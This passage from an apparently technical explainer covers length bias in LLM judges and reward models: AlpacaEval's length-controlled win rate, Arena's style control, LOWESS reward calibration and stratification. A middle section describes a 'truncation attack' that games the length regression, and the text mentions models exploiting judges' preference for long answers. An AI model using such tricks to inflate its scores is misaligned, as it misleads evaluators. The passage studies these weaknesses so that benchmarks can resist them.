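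The fitted formula can also predict how two models would do against each other. Against GPT-4 Preview, Claude 3 Opus has an LC win rate of 40.4% and Mistral Large has 32.7%. Leaving out the instruction term, these correspond to log-odds of −0.39 and −0.72. The difference of 0.33 implies that Claude 3 Opus would win about 58% of equal-length comparisons with Mistral Large. Dubois and colleagues use the same method to predict the leaderboard for any other reference model. Because the predictions come from comparisons with GPT-4 Preview, they assume that a judge's preferences between other models follow from how each one does against GPT-4 Preview.

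The adjustment moved many models on the leaderboard of March 2024, where the reference answers average 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | down 12 |

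Proprietary models mostly gained, because they tend to write shorter answers. The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Guanaco 13B's win rate fell slightly, even though its answers are shorter on average than the reference answers. A short average length doesn't guarantee a gain, because each model has its own slope and the formula depends on the whole spread of length differences.

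### How much length bias remains

To measure gameability, Dubois and colleagues ran six models three times each: once with no extra instruction, once with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once with a request to be concise but keep all the necessary information. An ideal correction would give a model nearly the same score each time if its answers were equally good.

The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures, with win rates converted to log-odds. It shows the shift in the LC win rate between the concise and verbose prompts as a percentage of the shift in the raw win rate. A value of 0% would mean the correction removed the whole effect of the prompt, and 100% would mean it removed none of it.

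| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: standard | Raw: verbose | LC: concise | LC: standard | LC: verbose | Shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Preview | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 58% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 58% |
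| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 67% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 115% |

GPT-4 Preview is the usual example, and the correction works well on it. Its raw win rate moves by 41 points between the concise and verbose prompts, while its LC win rate moves by fewer than 10. The correction also removes almost all of the shift for Mixtral, but more than half remains for the other four models. Claude 2.1's win rate moves by 15.2 points before the correction and 12.1 points after it. Alpaca's figure is imprecise because its raw win rates are so small that rounding matters, but there is no sign of an improvement.

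The paper's summary figure is more favorable than this, with the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the score, falling from 25% to 10%. The AlpacaEval documentation gives a fall from about 21% to 6%. Part of the improvement comes from the correction raising weak models' scores, which makes the same change in points smaller relative to the score.

The remaining movement is large enough to change the order of models. With the verbose prompt, Claude 2.1 has an LC win rate of 30.3%, just above GPT-4 (0613)'s 30.2% with the standard prompt. With the concise prompt, it scores 18.2%, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's 19.3% with the standard prompt. Dubois and colleagues describe the rankings as generally stable, but developers could gain several places with one sentence in the prompt.

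These movements are the most direct measure of residual length bias in the LC win rate, although a model told to be brief may also leave out something useful. The fitting procedure may also cause some of the movement. Each prompted version of a model gets its own fit, and a model told to be concise gives few answers as long as the reference answers, so the fit has little data for estimating the win rate at equal length.

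### The truncation attack

A developer who knows the formula could try to exploit it by leaving a model's answers intact only where they are clearly better than the reference answer and about as long, and cutting the rest to a few characters. The cut answers lose, but because they are so short, the regression can attribute the losses to length.

In a simplified case with 100 answers, the developer leaves five intact. These five are the same length as the reference answers and win 80% of the time. The other 95 are all shorter than the references by the same large amount and win 1% of the time, so the raw win rate is about 5%. A regression without penalties matches both groups' win rates exactly with a length slope of about 6. At equal length, it predicts a win rate of 80%, the same as that of the five intact answers.

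Dubois and colleagues tried this kind of attack on GPT-4's answers. The cut answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. Their LC win rate was 25.9% without a penalty on the slope and 12.2% with it.

The penalty discourages steep slopes. If it held the slope to 2 in the simplified case, the best fit would lower the model term to about −1.2 to account for the many losses, and the predicted win rate at equal length would fall from 80% to about 23%. The regression would then attribute more of the poor performance to the model and less to length.

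An LC win rate of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw figure, so the penalty weakens the attack without stopping it. The attack as tested wouldn't have been worth making, though, because the versions of GPT-4 near the top of the leaderboard had LC win rates of 30.2% or more with their answers intact. The test shows that the estimate can be far too high when the length of a model's answers depends on how good they are. This could also happen without any intent to cheat, in a milder form, if a model gave one-line refusals to instructions it couldn't handle.

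A stronger penalty would resist truncation better, but it would also flatten the slopes of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated, leaving more length bias in their scores. Dubois and colleagues kept the penalty weak enough that they saw no effect on those models.

### When the data can't support the prediction

The regression can estimate the win rate at equal length fairly directly if a model has many answers close to the reference length, some longer and some shorter. If nearly all the model's answers are longer, the regression must extrapolate to a length difference of zero, and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

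Suppose that all the answers from the model in the worked case are at least half a standard deviation longer than the reference answers. At half a standard deviation, the model wins 50.4% of the time, and the tanh curve continues down to 40.1% at equal length. But smaller length differences may not affect the judge. The true curve would then be flat below half a standard deviation, and the equal-length win rate would be 50.4%. Both curves fit the available answers equally well, but their LC win rates differ by about ten points.

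The missing condition, which statisticians call positivity, is that the data must include cases on both sides of the comparison. The problem also affects models that write briefly. Falcon 7B's answers average 478 characters, less than a quarter of the reference length, so its LC win rate of 4.0% is a prediction about answers much longer than the ones it usually gives. Such models get some of the largest relative adjustments, probably with the least data to support them. Before relying on an LC win rate, a user can at least count how many of the model's answers are longer than the reference answers, shorter, or close in length.

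A related problem arises if the length difference hardly varies. Suppose a model's answers average about 600 characters longer than the reference answers, with a standard deviation of 200. The rescaled difference is then around 3, and tanh is between 0.96 and 1 for almost every answer. The length term is nearly constant, so the regression can't separate it from the model term. If the raw win rate is 60%, the two terms must add up to about 0.4, but the verdicts give almost no information about how to split this total.

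| Model term | Length slope | Win rate at the actual lengths | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 55% |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 60% | 40% |

The penalty determines which of these fits the regression selects. If it applies only to the slope, it is smallest when the slope is zero, and the model keeps full credit for its long answers. If it applies equally to both terms, it is smallest when the total is split evenly between them. Neither result depends on how the judge would treat shorter answers, so a model that pads every answer by the same amount could escape most of the correction. It is unlikely to escape all of it on AlpacaEval, because both models' answer lengths vary from one instruction to the next, but the estimate becomes less reliable as the spread in length differences gets smaller relative to the average difference.

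Even with plenty of data around zero, a straight line in tanh may be the wrong shape. It always rises or always falls, so it can't represent the drop in win rate that Hu and colleagues found for very long answers. It also treats 500 extra characters the same way whether the reference answer has 300 characters or 4,000. Finally, it gives each model one slope for all instructions, although a judge might prefer longer essays but shorter replies to yes-or-no questions.

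Most of these choices are easy to change. Dubois and colleagues note that any length term keeps the win rate's symmetry if it is zero at equal length and changes sign when the models trade places. The logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths meets both conditions, and so does the cube of the length difference. If the LC win rate moves by several points between such versions, the result depends on the formula. The published scores come from a single version, so readers can't tell how sensitive they are to that choice.

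### A new judge, and the length to compare at

The slope describes how one judge responds to the length of one model's answers, and it may differ for another judge. In Soumik's tests, even the direction of the response varied. The formula can handle either direction, because a negative slope makes the adjustment raise the scores of long answers instead of lowering them. Someone who changes the judge should re-estimate the instruction difficulties as well as the slopes, because the original difficulties reflect GPT-4 Preview's verdicts on comparisons with its own answers.

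Some newer judges may have little length bias left to correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the benchmark MT-Bench with a measure based on length differences, and all had a verbosity bias below 0.011, about a tenth as large as comparable effects in studies from 2023. If that held on AlpacaEval, the raw and LC win rates would be nearly equal. However, the test used a single set of judging instructions, and the paper cautions against generalising from it. GPT-4o-mini had the largest bias, only 0.010, even though it strongly preferred elaborated answers in the experiments by Xu and colleagues.

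The AlpacaEval regression uses no human judgments. It estimates how strongly length predicts the judge's verdicts, then treats the whole effect as bias, including any part that reflects better content. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, fitted their LLMBar correction to human labels, which let it learn how far to discount length. With this correction, the judge's agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one of the deliberately misleading sets and from 63% to 80% on another. On ordinary pairs, where there was little bias to remove, it went from 94% to 93%.

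The correction also leaves other faults in the judge uncorrected. Researchers have reported that the same uninformative answer, given to every instruction, can score highly even with length control.

The formula sets the model's answer length equal to the reference model's, which may not be the length a user wants. Dubois and colleagues list this as a simplifying assumption. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that an evaluation should state the desired length instead of correcting for length later, because many instructions leave it open. For example, a question about a tennis player could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper's version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to 802 of the instructions. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the reference. A model that exceeds the limit loses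 automatically. Otherwise, an LLM judge compares the two answers as usual.

GPT-4 Preview broke the limit on 46.1% of these instructions and won 29.9% of its comparisons. Llama 3 70B broke it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Much of GPT-4 Preview's low score comes from automatic losses, so this benchmark measures both answer quality and how well a model keeps to a requested length. It also leaves some room for length bias, because a model only has to beat the reference answer and can still write up to the limit to do so.

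## Length terms in rating models and reward scores

AlpacaEval fits a separate length slope for each model, using that model's 805 comparisons with a single reference model. In Chatbot Arena, any model can face any other, on prompts written by visitors. To control the Arena's ranking for length, LMSYS (2024) added a length term to the rating formula and estimated one slope shared by all models. Another approach, available for reward models, is to estimate the average score at each length and subtract it from the scores of answers of that length.

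### Arena's style control

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, uses the Bradley–Terry model with a strength $\beta_m$ for each model $m$ in place of a reward score, so A beats B with probability $\sigma(\beta_A-\beta_B)$. A logistic regression finds the strengths that best predict which side won each vote. Each vote is a row of data with one column per model, containing 1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. Arena, as the site is now called, multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000 for display, which doesn't change the predictions.

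Style control adds four columns, for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_{\text{length}}+\gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}}+\gamma_3 z_{\text{bold}}+\gamma_4 z_{\text{lists}}\big)$$

The length feature is the difference in tokens divided by the total, where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of the two answers:

$$z_{\text{length}}=\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\ln\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\Big)$$

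Comparing a 520-token answer with a 500-token one gives 0.02, while comparing a 40-token answer with a 20-token one gives 0.33. Arena's length term, as the tanh form shows, levels off along the same kind of curve as AlpacaEval's but depends on the ratio of the lengths instead of their difference.

When all four features are zero, only the strengths remain, so a style-controlled rating predicts votes between answers that match in length and formatting. For example, suppose A's answers are always twice as long as B's, with the same formatting, and win 55% of the votes. The length feature is then 1/3, and a 55% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.20. If $\gamma_1$ is 1, length contributes 0.33 to those log-odds, so A's strength must be 0.13 below B's. At equal length, A would win about 47% of the votes.

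### One slope for all models

Sharing a slope across models helps with two weaknesses of the AlpacaEval fit. If a model pads every answer by the same amount, its own regression has almost no variation in length differences from which to estimate a slope. The Arena can estimate the slope from votes between other models, whose length differences vary from prompt to prompt, and apply it to the padded answers. The truncation attack is also harder, because one model's battles have little influence on a slope estimated from all the votes.

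The drawback of a shared length slope is that it assumes voters respond to length the same way whichever model wrote the answer. If the true slope were 2 for one model and 0 for another, a shared slope of 1 would leave the first model with half of its length advantage and wrongly penalise the second, which gained nothing from length. Separate slopes can avoid this problem if each model has enough data.

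In August 2024, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most frontier models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length was the dominant style factor, and Li and colleagues call the formatting effects second-order. Soumik found the reverse for three of five LLM judges.

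### Whether voters are biased

An LLM judge is used in place of human raters, so it is wrong if it prefers longer answers more than people do. Arena's voters are the people whose preferences are being measured, and they may have wanted longer answers to the prompts they wrote. The uncontrolled rating measures which model they prefer, and the style-controlled rating estimates which model they would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting.

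Li and colleagues call length a confounder, though they say that what counts as one is partly a matter of interpretation. Strictly, a confounder influences both the choice of model and the vote. Length is a result of which models the site picks for a battle, not an influence on that choice, so it is a mediator, as in Dubois and colleagues' account. Removing its effect therefore changes what the leaderboard measures rather than repairing a faulty comparison.

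The second measure is still desirable because a long answer may look more thorough than it is. But the regression can't separate this effect from a real improvement in the answer. Li and colleagues give the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would provide better evidence than votes on answers whose content also differs.

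### Arena in 2026 and Scale's Showdown

Arena still uses style control, and its *FAQ* lists the ease of adding such features as one reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard switched to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. One set of style coefficients may therefore not suit every kind of prompt. The exception also suggests that style control is the default for ordinary chat.

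In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for battles within an ongoing chat. One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage that models have when the earlier turns were written by a model from the same organisation. Screen position is a much clearer case of bias than length, since it can't make an answer more useful. The code behind Arena's leaderboards is open source, published as *Arena-Rank* under the site's former name, LMArena, and the package's examples include the style-controlled ranking.

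Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking, based on votes by users of Scale's chat application. Its formula also uses the same style coefficients for all models, but the features are the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements and loading time. The token difference enters linearly, so 2,000 extra tokens add twice as much to the log-odds as 1,000. In the votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

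The table shows how each control changed the ranks of six models. Models can share a rank if the votes don't clearly separate them.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
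| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and dropped the most under the length control. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text, so the Markdown control raised it four places, but the other two controls moved it back to its original rank.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that they interpreted the wait as a sign of careful thought, though unmeasured differences between the answers could also explain the preference. If Scale AI is right, users can reward something that has no value to them, which makes it more plausible that they sometimes do the same with length.

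### Subtracting a curve from reward scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct individual scores instead of a rating. They assume that a reward model's score for an answer $x$ is the sum of a calibrated reward $r^*$ and a bonus $b$ that depends only on the answer's length $|x|$:

$$r(x)=r^*(x)+b(|x|)$$

The method estimates the length bonus from the average reward at each length, using a standard technique called LOWESS (locally weighted scatterplot smoothing). The only input is a set of answers with their lengths and rewards.

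1. For each answer, find the fraction of the collection closest to it in length. Huang and colleagues use a third for large collections.
2. Give each of these neighbours the weight $(1-(d/D)^3)^3$, where $d$ is its distance in length and $D$ is the distance of the furthest neighbour. A neighbour halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way has 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of reward on length with these weights, and take its value at the answer's own length.
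4. Repeat the fit several times, giving less weight to answers whose rewards are far from the curve.
5. Subtract the final fitted value from the answer's reward.

If a 2,000-character answer has a reward of 1.8 and the curve is at 1.6 for that length, its calibrated reward is 0.2. If a 1,000-character answer has a reward of 1.5 and the curve is at 1.1, its calibrated reward is 0.4, so the shorter answer wins. The method needs no human labels or retraining. It calibrated 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor.

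The method makes three assumptions, two of which are fairly mild. There must be enough answers around every length, and the length bonus must change gradually with length. The third assumption is that true quality is independent of length, so the average difference in true reward between answers of any two lengths is zero. The method therefore treats the whole rise in average reward with length as bias.

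This is a stronger assumption than AlpacaEval or Arena makes about differences between models. Their formulas have a term for each model's strength, so a strong model can write long answers without making the length slope steeper. LOWESS has no such term. If a collection contains a weak model that always writes 500 characters and gets a reward of 0, and a strong model that always writes 2,000 and gets 1, the LOWESS curve rises from 0 to 1 even if the reward model has no length bias. Subtracting the curve then gives the two models equal scores.

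Huang and colleagues consider independence a reasonable assumption for a general set of prompts but accept that it can fail on a narrower set, such as prompts that all ask for short answers. They therefore offer a multiplier that controls how much of the curve to subtract.

### How well the calibration works

The first test used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Across 33 reward models, LOWESS reduced the mean absolute rank correlation between reward and length from 0.293 to 0.023. It raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average, though five models' scores fell slightly. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from first subtracting a fixed penalty per character and then applying LOWESS.

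Mathematically, applying the fixed penalty first should make no difference, because it tilts every local line by the same amount and cancels out when the fitted curve is subtracted. The additional 0.18 points probably come from a detail of how the researchers combined the two steps, so 2.93 is the safer figure for LOWESS itself.

In a second test, Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to judge the models on AlpacaEval. They measured gameability as Dubois and colleagues had, averaging it over five models, and also applied AlpacaEval's LC regression to the same rewards.

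| Reward model | Fixed penalty | LC regression | LOWESS | Penalty, then LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 13.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% | 25.6% |
| GRM Llama 3 8B (distill) | 12.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% | 16.7% |
| FsfairX Llama 3 | 20.2% | 12.7% | 10.1% | 19.0% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 18.5% | 13.8% | 10.6% | 17.5% |
| GRM Llama 3 8B (sftreg) | 23.4% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 14.8% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 20.5% | 14.2% | 10.5% | 19.8% |
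| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 22.0% | 13.5% | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 37.8% | 18.3% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

LOWESS has lower gameability than the LC regression for all eight. One likely reason is that LOWESS fits a single curve to the answers of 184 models, while the LC regression fits each prompted version of a model separately.

Low gameability alone doesn't make a score good, since a judge that gave every model 50% would have no gameability. Agreement with Arena's rankings is better evidence. Rankings calibrated with LOWESS agreed with Arena's about as well as those from the LC regression, and the calibrated FsfairX model reached a rank correlation of 0.951 with Arena's August 2024 ranking. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-4's verdicts. They converted its preference probabilities to log-odds and fitted the curve to the length difference, and the resulting ranking agreed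 with Arena's about as well as AlpacaEval's own LC ranking did.

Calibrating for Markdown instead of length gained 1.86 points on RewardBench. Calibrating for both gained 2.58 points, less than calibrating for length alone. The two features probably overlap. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the query to the measured biases.

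### Why a fixed penalty works less well

The usual quick correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

$$\hat r(x)=r(x)-\alpha|x|$$

Huang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001, following earlier work. An answer that is 600 characters longer than the other answer then loses 0.6 points. If the two are otherwise equal, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 35%. A 2,000-character difference subtracts 2 points and lowers the chance to 12%.

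Whether this penalty is too large or too small depends on the reward model, because reward scores have no common unit. The penalty had no effect on most reward models derived from DPO, whose scores are usually large, and it did not help Eurus. In other models it created a preference for shorter answers. Across the 33 models on RewardBench, it lowered the mean absolute correlation with length only to 0.209.

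The same $\alpha$ has a much larger effect on AlpacaEval than on RewardBench because AlpacaEval pairs differ more in length. About 60% of RewardBench pairs differ by less than 600 characters, compared with under 40% on AlpacaEval. A developer would need to tune $\alpha$ for each combination of reward model and data, while LOWESS adapts to both.

The penalty does nearly as well when length differences are small. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used rewards to choose DPO training pairs from several answers by the same model, and about 80% of these pairs differed in length by less than 600 characters. The table shows the resulting LC win rates on AlpacaEval.

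| Chat model and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Fixed penalty | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |

The penalty achieves more than two thirds of the improvement that LOWESS makes over the original reward.

### What a zero correlation leaves open

The fall in correlation to 0.023 mainly shows that the smoothing worked. Subtracting the curve removes the part of the reward that length predicts, so the remaining scores are almost uncorrelated with length, whatever caused the original correlation. Huang and colleagues also measured the correlation on the same answers they used to fit the curve.

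If a reward model favours longer answers on some prompts and shorter ones on others, the two biases can cancel out, leaving no overall correlation between score and length. A single curve can't correct either bias.

Calibration can even create a bias toward short answers. Reber and colleagues found that changing length alone often affects rewards much less than comparing long and short answers suggests. Suppose the average reward rises by 0.5 between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, but padding an answer from 1,000 to 2,000 raises its reward by only 0.1. Calibration subtracts the 0.5, so the same padding then lowers the reward by 0.4. Training a chat model on these scores would favor answers that are too short.

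Removing all dependence on length may also be the wrong target. On RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, and 90% on its hardest chat questions. Huang and colleagues got the best average gain by subtracting 1.4 times the curve, which pushes the reward models toward shorter answers. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may therefore come from the lengths of its answers rather than better recognition of quality. Fein and colleagues aim only to stop length from affecting the reward when correctness is held fixed.

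### Accounting for length during training

Developers can also deal with length while training the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, trains the model with separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that ODIN's assumption of a linear relation between length and reward is too simple. In their method, FiMi-RM, a small network learns to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model is then trained to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two to keep the estimated relation between length and reward up to date.

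The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore lower a long answer's score for extra length that had not raised it.

Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy separately on pairs where people preferred the longer answer (58% of the total) and pairs where they preferred the shorter one.

| Reward model | Qwen: all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Gemma: all | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
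|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM's overall accuracy is close to that of the ordinary reward models, but it depends much less on whether the longer answer is the better one. If pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter answer is better count equally, FiMi-RM's accuracy is 69.7% with Qwen and 67.7% with Gemma, compared with 68.8% and 64.2% for the ordinary models.

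Using FiMi-RM to label DPO training pairs raised Qwen's LC win rate against its starting model from 58.6% to 62.2%, while its average answer length fell from 254 to 174 tokens. Gemma's LC win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%. Zhao and colleagues still question whether zero correlation is the right goal, since people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal regularisation term to reward training. It reports that Llama 3 8B performed better when trained with the resulting reward model than with an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

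Cai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, instead teach the reward model that the right length depends on the instruction. The usual Bradley–Terry comparison has one prompt and two answers. Cai and colleagues add comparisons with one answer and two prompts, the original prompt and a version with a length requirement. The preferred answer from the original data should score higher with the original prompt than with a requirement it presumably breaks. The rejected answer should score higher with a requirement it presumably meets than with the original prompt. The reward model can't learn these comparisons by favouring long answers, because the answer is the same on both sides. Cai and colleagues report better reward accuracy than ODIN and shorter answers after DPO, though their conference slides give no figures.

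## Stratifying and matching on length

AlpacaEval and Arena both correct for length with a formula, and their scores will be inaccurate if the formula misrepresents how length affects preferences. Stratification and matching avoid the need for a formula by comparing answers whose lengths differ from the reference answers' by similar amounts, so length affects the result less.

### Win rates within length bins

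Stratification begins by sorting the comparisons into bins, or strata, according to their length difference. If bin $B_k$ holds $n_k$ comparisons and $f_i$ is the judge's preference probability on instruction $i$, the stratified win rate is

$$100\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar f_k,\qquad \bar f_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in B_k} f_i,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1$$

The table shows an invented model's results on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

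| Length difference in characters | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 600 shorter | 40 | 22% |
| 200 to 600 shorter | 105 | 31% |
| Within 200 | 200 | 40% |
| 200 to 600 longer | 260 | 49% |
| More than 600 longer | 200 | 55% |

The result depends on the weights $w_k$. Weighting each bin by its number of comparisons gives 44.6%, which is the raw win rate, so it makes no adjustment for length. Equal weights give 39.4%. Putting all the weight on the middle bin gives 40% but uses only a quarter of the data.

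An estimate of the equal-length win rate that uses all the bins should weight them symmetrically around zero, so that answers 200 to 600 characters longer count as much as answers 200 to 600 characters shorter. The advantage of the long answers then roughly cancels the disadvantage of the short ones, though not exactly in the table, where very short answers lose 18 points and very long ones gain only 15. Symmetric weights also keep the win rate symmetric, since swapping the two models moves each comparison to the opposite bin. A leaderboard should use the same bins and weights for every model, or the scores won't be comparable.

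### The length-balanced win rate

The length-balanced win rate is the simplest case. It uses two bins, one for answers longer than the reference and one for shorter answers, and weights them equally. Viet Hoang Tran Duong suggested it for AlpacaEval in early 2024, before Dubois and colleagues published their regression.

Two bins are too coarse to remove the whole effect of length. Imagine a judge that looks at nothing else, so that a model wins 50% of the time at equal length and 2 points more for every 100 extra characters. Two models, A and B, have these results:

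| | Longer answers | Win rate when longer | Shorter answers | Win rate when shorter | Raw win rate | Length-balanced win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, by 600 characters on average | 62% | 20%, by 200 | 46% | 58.8% | 54% |
| B | 20%, by 200 characters on average | 54% | 80%, by 600 | 38% | 41.2% | 46% |

Both models should score 50%. Balancing reduces the gap between them from 17.6 points to 8, but A still leads because its longer answers exceed the reference length by more than B's do, and its shorter answers fall short of it by less.

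A nearly empty bin causes a second problem. If only 20 of a model's 805 answers are shorter than the reference, each of those 20 counts about 39 times as much in the length-balanced win rate as each of the other 785. If every verdict is a full win or loss, the standard error rises from about 1.8 percentage points for the raw win rate to about 5.7 for the length-balanced one.

This also makes the truncation attack very effective. In the simplified case described earlier, if the five intact answers are slightly longer than the references, they are the only answers in the longer bin. The length-balanced win rate is then the average of their 80% win rate and the truncated answers' 1%, or 40.5%, compared with a raw win rate of about 5%. When Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers, the length-balanced score rose by 40.8 points. Requiring a minimum number of comparisons in each bin would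 block the crudest versions of the attack.

### How many bins are enough

The statistician William Cochran worked out in 1968 how much bias stratification removes when two groups differ in a single variable that affects the outcome. To apply his result here, take two models as the groups and the length difference as the variable. The bias is the part of the gap between their raw win rates that comes from length. With bins of equal size and the same weights for both models, the figures are:

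| Number of bins | Bias removed | What remains of a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 79% | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 86% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 90% | 1.0 point |
| 6 | 92% | 0.8 points |

The remaining bias comes from variation in length inside the bins. If $s^2$ is the variance of the length difference over all comparisons and $s_k^2$ its variance within bin $k$, then for two models whose average lengths are close,

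$$\text{share of bias remaining}\approx\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k^2}{s^2}$$

Splitting a normal distribution at its mean gives two halves, each with 36% of the original variance, so two bins leave 36% of the bias. Each additional bin removes less bias because less variation remains.

These figures assume that the win rate rises linearly with the length difference, and that length differences are normally distributed, with similar averages and the same spread for both models. Judges' preferences usually level off for long answers, and a few very long answers can widen the outermost bin. The length-balanced win rate splits answers at a length difference of zero rather than at the middle of the distribution, so it matches the first row only if about half of each model's answers are longer than the reference.

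Medical researchers often cite a similar figure of 90% for five bins based on the propensity score, which is each patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment. *The performance of different propensity score methods for estimating marginal hazard ratios* limits the figure to effects measured as a difference in averages or proportions. That includes a difference between two win rates but not a difference in log-odds.

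Since nobody knows in advance whether the assumptions hold, *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* recommends repeating the analysis with a different number of strata. On AlpacaEval, five equal bins would hold 161 comparisons each, and ten would hold about 80. If the gap between two models changes by several points when the number of bins goes from five to ten, length differences within the bins are probably still affecting it.

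Cochran's result is about comparing two groups, so it doesn't guarantee that either model's score equals its equal-length win rate. If most models on a leaderboard write less than the reference model, most equal-sized bins will cover length differences below zero. The comparison between models can then be fair even if all their scores are too low.

### Keeping only answers of similar length

Matching by tolerance keeps only the comparisons in one narrow bin around zero. With $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ for the lengths of the evaluated and reference answers, a comparison stays in if

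$$|\ell_m-\ell_b|\le\tau\qquad\text{or, using the ratio,}\qquad \left|\ln\frac{\ell_m}{\ell_b}\right|\le\tau$$

The matched win rate is the unweighted average over the remaining comparisons. A fixed tolerance of 200 characters is strict for an essay and very loose for a one-line reply, so the ratio is usually better when answers vary widely in length.

A narrower tolerance removes more of the length effect but also discards more data. Medical researchers face the same tradeoff when they match patients. According to *Real-world performance of large-scale propensity score adjustment strategies*, they typically accept a match within 0.2 standard deviations on a transformed propensity score. The next table shows how many of 805 comparisons would remain if an evaluator used 0.2 standard deviations as the tolerance for length differences, assuming the differences follow a normal distribution.

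| Average length difference, in standard deviations | Share kept | Comparisons kept | Standard error at a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 128 | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 9.7% | 78 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | 2.2% | 18 | 11.8 points |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1 or 2 | no usable estimate |

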